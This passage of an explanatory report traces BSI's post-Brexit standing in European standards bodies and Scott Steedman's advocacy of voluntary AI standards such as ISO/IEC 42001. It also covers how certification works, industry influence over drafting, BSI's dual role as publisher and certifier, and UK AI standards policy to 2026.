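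BSI kept almost everything that mattered to the people writing standards. *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC*, from the testing and measurement trade association BMTA, lists the rights to take part in technical work, propose new standards, run committees and nominate their chairs. BSI also kept its seats on the two technical boards, which manage the committees' work.

BMTA reported "some changes" to how BSI would be represented in the governing bodies but did not specify them. BSI kept some role in CEN's leadership. CEN listed Steedman as a board member in its annual report for 2020, and BSI still listed him as one in 2025. Any loss was therefore in BSI's standing or voting power at the top of the organisations, rather than in its influence on the text of a particular standard.

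### The case for looser ties

Full membership also meant that BSI still had to withdraw any British standard that conflicted with a European one. Critics of close alignment with Europe saw this as an obstacle to trade with the United States. The US government argues that a standard can be international if people from any country can help to write it, whoever publishes it. Some American standards bodies let foreign companies and experts join their committees directly, and their standards are used around the world. BSI cannot adopt any of these as a British Standard if it conflicts with a European one.

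Livermore told the Lords in 2017 that rules agreed as a compromise between 28 countries could unduly burden businesses, especially those that did not export. He was talking about the information that EU consumer law required firms to provide, but the same argument applies to a standard negotiated by 34 countries.

Steedman gave BSI's answer in evidence to another Lords sub-committee in October 2020. The House of Lords European Union Committee printed the evidence in *General FTA provisions* (2020). He considered a standard international only if national bodies had a systematic way to influence it. An American organisation might welcome British experts, he said, but it gave the UK no seat. He warned against copying the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada because, he said, its terms had been used in Mexico to get foreign standards accepted in place of national ones.

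He also doubted that the United States could offer equal access in return. An American firm whose standard gained official status in Britain could sell across the whole country, while a British firm selling in the United States would still face federal, state and city requirements. Even the Port Authority of New York had its own building regulations.

Steedman suggested that the two countries recognise the results of each other's approval processes instead. Carmakers, for example, could crash-test a model on only one side of the Atlantic. Each country would keep its own standard but accept that the other's process made cars safe enough. He did not think that countries could recognise different standards as equivalent, because the standards, like one metre and three feet, are not the same.

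CEN's rules limited what BSI could publish, but they had less effect on what firms could sell, because British law did not oblige firms to follow the standards. The critics' concern about cost was still reasonable, since a firm that departed from a designated standard might have to pay for an outside examination.

BSI could also point out that European standards can include national notes or annexes where a country's law is stricter, as the UK's is on the fire safety of some nightwear. Common standards had also greatly simplified trade. BSI estimated that, over 30 years, about 20,000 European standards had replaced some 160,000 national ones across Europe.

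Steedman's argument for national representation was weaker on consumer protection. Sue Davies of the consumer organisation Which? gave the example of the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards that governments negotiate through the UN. One Codex standard permits hormones in beef production, a practice the UK bans. The UK had a voice in Codex, but that did not guarantee the standard its consumers wanted. Steedman replied that Codex standards take effect in Britain through regulation, so the government could still set its own requirements.

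BSI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because giving American standards the same official status would have created competition for its own. But Make UK, which represents manufacturers and does not depend on selling standards, was wary of American demands too. Its director of international affairs, Richard Rumbelow, told the same hearing that moving away from the European system would add costs for firms that sold to the EU and might lead some supply chains to bypass the UK.

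## Director-General and AI standards, 2021 to 2026

Steedman was still Director of Standards in February 2020, when the trade press published his update in *BSI issues update on Brexit and standards* (2020). By November 2021, when CEN and CENELEC confirmed BSI's membership, he had become Director-General, Standards. His title probably changed more than his job, because BSI's bye-laws still provide for a Director of Standards.

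BSI lists Steedman's seats at ISO, IEC and CEN. He is also BSI's nominee on the advisory council of CWEIC, a Commonwealth business network. BSI still listed him as Director-General in July 2026, and no news of a departure or successor had appeared by early December.

In 2025 he also became the first chair of the committee that oversees ISO and IEC's work on machine-readable standards. Most standards are written for people to read, so an engineer who needs a load limit has to find the right clause, check for amendments and copy the figure into a design program. ISO and IEC want to label each part of the text so that the program can find the figure automatically.

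In his review for BSI's 2025 annual report, Steedman wrote that BSI was working on AI tools to split existing standards into their component parts, and that the technical committees would then check the results. The committees will need to do this because a requirement separated from its exceptions could mislead an engineer who relies on it.

### Steedman's case for AI standards

Steedman made most of his public statements on AI in the weeks around two events. The first was the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where the UK government brought countries and companies together at Bletchley Park to discuss the most advanced models. On 26 October, BSI held an event nearby in Milton Keynes with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

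In BSI's *Minister calls for more collaboration to accelerate AI adoption*, Steedman said that international standards and assurance, meaning checks on whether organisations and products do what they should, could help people deploy AI safely. He offered BSI as a place where industry, academics, government and the wider public could work on "a framework of rules and practices". He expected the framework to speed up innovation and reassure consumers.

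The second event was the UK launch of ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management system standard for AI, on 16 January 2024. In BSI's *First-in-kind global guidance to support responsible AI management published* (2024), Steedman argued that British organisations were already using AI widely "despite the lack of an established regulatory framework". Governments were still considering how to regulate AI and the public wanted protection in the meantime, so an international standard could help companies to use it responsibly.

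He named discrimination, "safety blind spots" and loss of privacy as dangers of the race to develop AI. He gave medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and digital assistants as examples of products that already used AI.

His claim about public demand rested on a BSI poll of 10,000 adults in nine countries, in which 61 per cent wanted international guidelines for AI. The poll suggests that people want rules, but not that voluntary ones would satisfy them. The case for a standard as a stopgap also depends on who adopts it, since careless companies can ignore ISO/IEC 42001, though careful ones may use it to find risks they have missed.

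The standard has also had to stand in for regulation for nearly three years, longer than the phrase "while governments consider" might have suggested in 2024. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, still found the UK's law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee noted that many existing laws may apply to AI systems, but no single body co-ordinates their enforcement. This gives some support to Steedman's view that companies needed guidance before the law was settled.

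BSI scheduled Steedman to open its AI Technology & Standards Summit on 22 October 2024 (BSI, 2024). It also listed him as a speaker at its annual general meeting on 21 May 2025, during a conference on protecting consumers in the age of AI (BSI, 2025).

In his review of 2025, he said that BSI had worked with DSIT, regulators and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, to make standards part of the country's plans for AI. He also said that BSI had played a leading role in aligning new standards with coming laws, including quality management standards linked to the EU AI Act. In 2024 he had presented a standard as guidance for companies waiting for regulation, but by 2025 he was also describing standards that would help them comply with it.

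None of these statements covers catastrophic risk, such as an advanced AI system escaping human control or helping someone to make a biological weapon, and no statement by Steedman on the subject has been found elsewhere. He has focused on organisations that adopt AI in ordinary products and services, which are also the main users of ISO/IEC 42001.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 works much like ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that grew out of BS 7799. It sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or buys. The organisation first decides which activities and AI systems to cover. Its leaders then set a policy and make named people responsible for carrying it out.

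The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and choose measures to deal with them. It compares those measures with the 38 controls in an annex and justifies any controls it leaves out. The controls cover matters such as data quality, information for users and a way for staff to report concerns. A separate impact assessment considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society, because a system that benefits the company can harm the people it makes decisions about. The organisation must then monitor how well the arrangements work, audit them internally and correct any failures.

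BSI (2025) reported that the organisations it had certified to the standard included KPMG Australia, part of the international accountancy and consulting network. Such a firm might want to use a language model to summarise clients' contracts. Its risk assessment could find that the model might miss an important clause, or that confidential text might reach an outside supplier. The firm could then require a lawyer to check each summary against the contract, and restrict staff to a version of the model that keeps the text private. If its error log later showed that the model often missed termination clauses, the firm would have to find out why and change the process.

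A certification auditor would examine the firm's assessments, interview its staff and check a sample of records to see whether the firm followed the process. The auditor would not normally test the model on a thousand contracts to count the clauses it missed.

The standard also leaves organisations a lot of freedom. Gavin Jones, who manages the development of AI standards at BSI, told Martin Cooper of BCS, the professional body for computing, that organisations could combine the standard with other frameworks and their own experience. This lets hospitals, banks and software companies all use it. But it sets no maximum error rate, so two certified organisations could reasonably accept very different levels of risk.

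A certificate therefore shows that an organisation has a working process for managing AI, but not that a particular model is accurate, unbiased or hard to misuse. Nor would it show that an advanced model refuses dangerous requests or behaves the same way in use as in tests. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so customers need to check that its scope includes the system they are buying.

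In 2025 BSI began to sell separate assessments of AI performance, which cover how a system behaves and what results it produces. It also awarded its first "Mark of Trust" for AI performance. These services suggest that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show how well an AI system performs.

### Slow drafting and the weight of industry

Critics of AI standards often say that committees work too slowly for the technology. Jones acknowledged that standards take time, mainly because their writers have to reach consensus. Thirty-eight countries contributed to the text of ISO/IEC 42001.

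The stages he described take at least 13 months: nine or more for drafting, two for public comment and two for a final ballot. Agreeing the scope and discussing the comments take more time. BSI published the standard on 18 December 2023, so on this timetable work would have started before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

This did not make the standard obsolete, because it specifies a process rather than a technology. A company must assess the risks of a new kind of model even if nobody foresaw it when the standard was written. A standard that set detailed tests for a model would go out of date much sooner. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's strategy for digital standards, adds that voluntary standards can adapt more easily than legislation. But that does not mean they can keep up with AI developers.

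Steedman hopes that machine-readable standards will eventually allow "dynamic updates in real time", based on users' experience. This could work well for correcting an error or linking to a new edition, but it is harder to see how a committee could change a requirement in real time and still consult the public for two months. BSI's faster documents, such as the PAS, already involve a trade-off between speed and consultation.

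Another objection is that industry has too much influence over the text. BSI's AI committee, known as ART/1, has about 150 experts. Jones named eight of the organisations they come from:

- five companies: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Qualcomm and the law firm DLA Piper;
- two parts of government: DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre;
- one professional body, BCS.

He added that more than 40 small and medium-sized firms took part. None of the eight is a consumer or human rights group, though his list was only a selection. Seventeen of the committee's experts joined the international working group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, alongside more than 80 from other countries.

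Companies have knowledge that the committees need, and small firms may not want the same things as Microsoft. Consumer representatives can block a text, but only if they have the time and technical knowledge to follow the drafting for a year or more, which a large company can pay its staff to do.

Steedman has responded by bringing more consumer representatives into the system. He wrote that BSI had made special efforts to train new ones in 2025, and BSI hosted the annual meeting of ISO's consumer policy committee in London. According to SecurityBrief UK, the drafting group for a recent AI quality standard connected with the EU AI Act included civil society representatives, regulators and academics as well as AI companies.

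At a summit in Korea in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU committed to taking more account of human rights and of how people experience AI in practice (techUK, 2025). BSI's training is the more practical response, because a commitment to human rights has little effect on a draft standard unless someone on the committee argues for it.

### BSI as publisher and certifier of AI standards

BSI's two roles create a more specific problem in AI, because it published ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain, promoted it to companies and then sold certification against it. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of certifiers, accredited BSI for this work before any other company. BSI also holds American and Dutch accreditation, and says nobody else has this combination.

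The same overlap exists in Europe. Steedman's side of BSI has helped shape standards for the EU AI Act, while BSI's certification business is preparing to assess products under that law. Certification bodies also helped draft the AI quality standard that SecurityBrief UK described.

The sums involved are still small. BSI reported that its AI services grew strongly in 2025 "from a relatively small base", and that it had issued "several" ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. BSI's incentive comes mostly from the business it expects to win later.

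BSI had limited scope to favour its own services through ISO/IEC 42001 because it did not control the text. It was one of 38 national participants, and any competent certifier can compete with it for the audits. Its charter and the ring-fencing of its standards work add some protection in the UK. In a statement for its 125th anniversary, BSI (2026) said that although it operates commercially, it reinvests in its mission "to serve the public good". This is a weaker safeguard, because a non-profit organisation can still favour its own services.

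ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know. BSI said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that AI developers provided many of these services, which raised doubts about their independence. BSI's global digital director warned of "a 'wild west' of unchecked providers".

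The new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, gives accreditation bodies such as UKAS a common basis for judging certifiers. It should reduce the chance that an auditor who understands only general business processes accepts a risk assessment that ignores biased training data. But it was published 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI had already certified KPMG Australia and others by then.

It also covers only the certification of AI management systems, not model testing or advice on AI ethics. It does not remove BSI's commercial interest either, since BSI convened the British experts who helped write the rules for both BSI and its competitors. It is a good answer to the concern that auditors are incompetent, but only a partial answer to the concern about BSI's two roles.

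Most organisations are not yet at the stage where certification would matter. *Human by Design* (2026), BSI's report on AI and work, cited BSI's own finding that only 38 per cent of organisations had an AI governance programme, while 75 per cent had experienced an AI failure in the previous year. BSI sells remedies for both problems, so the figures need some caution. If the first figure is roughly right, though, voluntary guidance has not yet reached most of the organisations it is meant for.

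### UK policy on AI standards

The government's view of standards is close to Steedman's. In its digital standards strategy of 17 June 2026, it called them "a more flexible alternative to regulation" and made AI one of its priorities. It plans to monitor British participation in standards bodies, train experts and civil servants, and report progress every year. It will also support participation through the AI Standards Hub, which BSI runs with the National Physical Laboratory and the Alan Turing Institute. The action plan contains no spending figures or numerical targets, so it will be hard to judge whether the government has done enough.

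BSI is important to this policy, but other bodies also produce standards. The government gives the example of EN 304 223, an ETSI standard for the cyber security of AI. DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre did much to shape it, and it draws on a British code of practice. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, which ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves to each organisation.

The government also wants a larger market for outside checks on AI, and set out its plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In June 2026 it launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BSI could gain a lot of business from this policy, but so could its competitors.

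The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted the government to go further. It reported on 14 September 2026 that large AI developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A voluntary standard cannot correct that. A company that ignores ISO/IEC 42001 may lose its certificate, but that does not help someone its software has unfairly rejected for a job.

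Eight days later, the prime minister warned the UN General Assembly that AI would multiply the threat from hostile disinformation and cyber-attacks (Burnham, *PM speech at UNGA*, 2026). He also promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek agreement on common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He wanted these to provide the transparency and access needed to develop AI safely.

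Burnham probably had more in mind than documents like ISO/IEC 42001. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports him saying that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies. Experts from those companies help to write standards in the system Steedman works in. Governments could still use technical standards to fill in the detail of an agreement, much as designated standards support British regulations.

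Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker with ties to the United States, the EU, China and India, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The day before his speech, Norway and Finland launched their own initiative for international control of AI, with support from more than 20 countries. But President Trump rejects the kind of global AI rules Burnham wants, Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could prevent an agreement there. ISO and IEC can approve a standard without American support, but companies in the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, would be free to ignore it.
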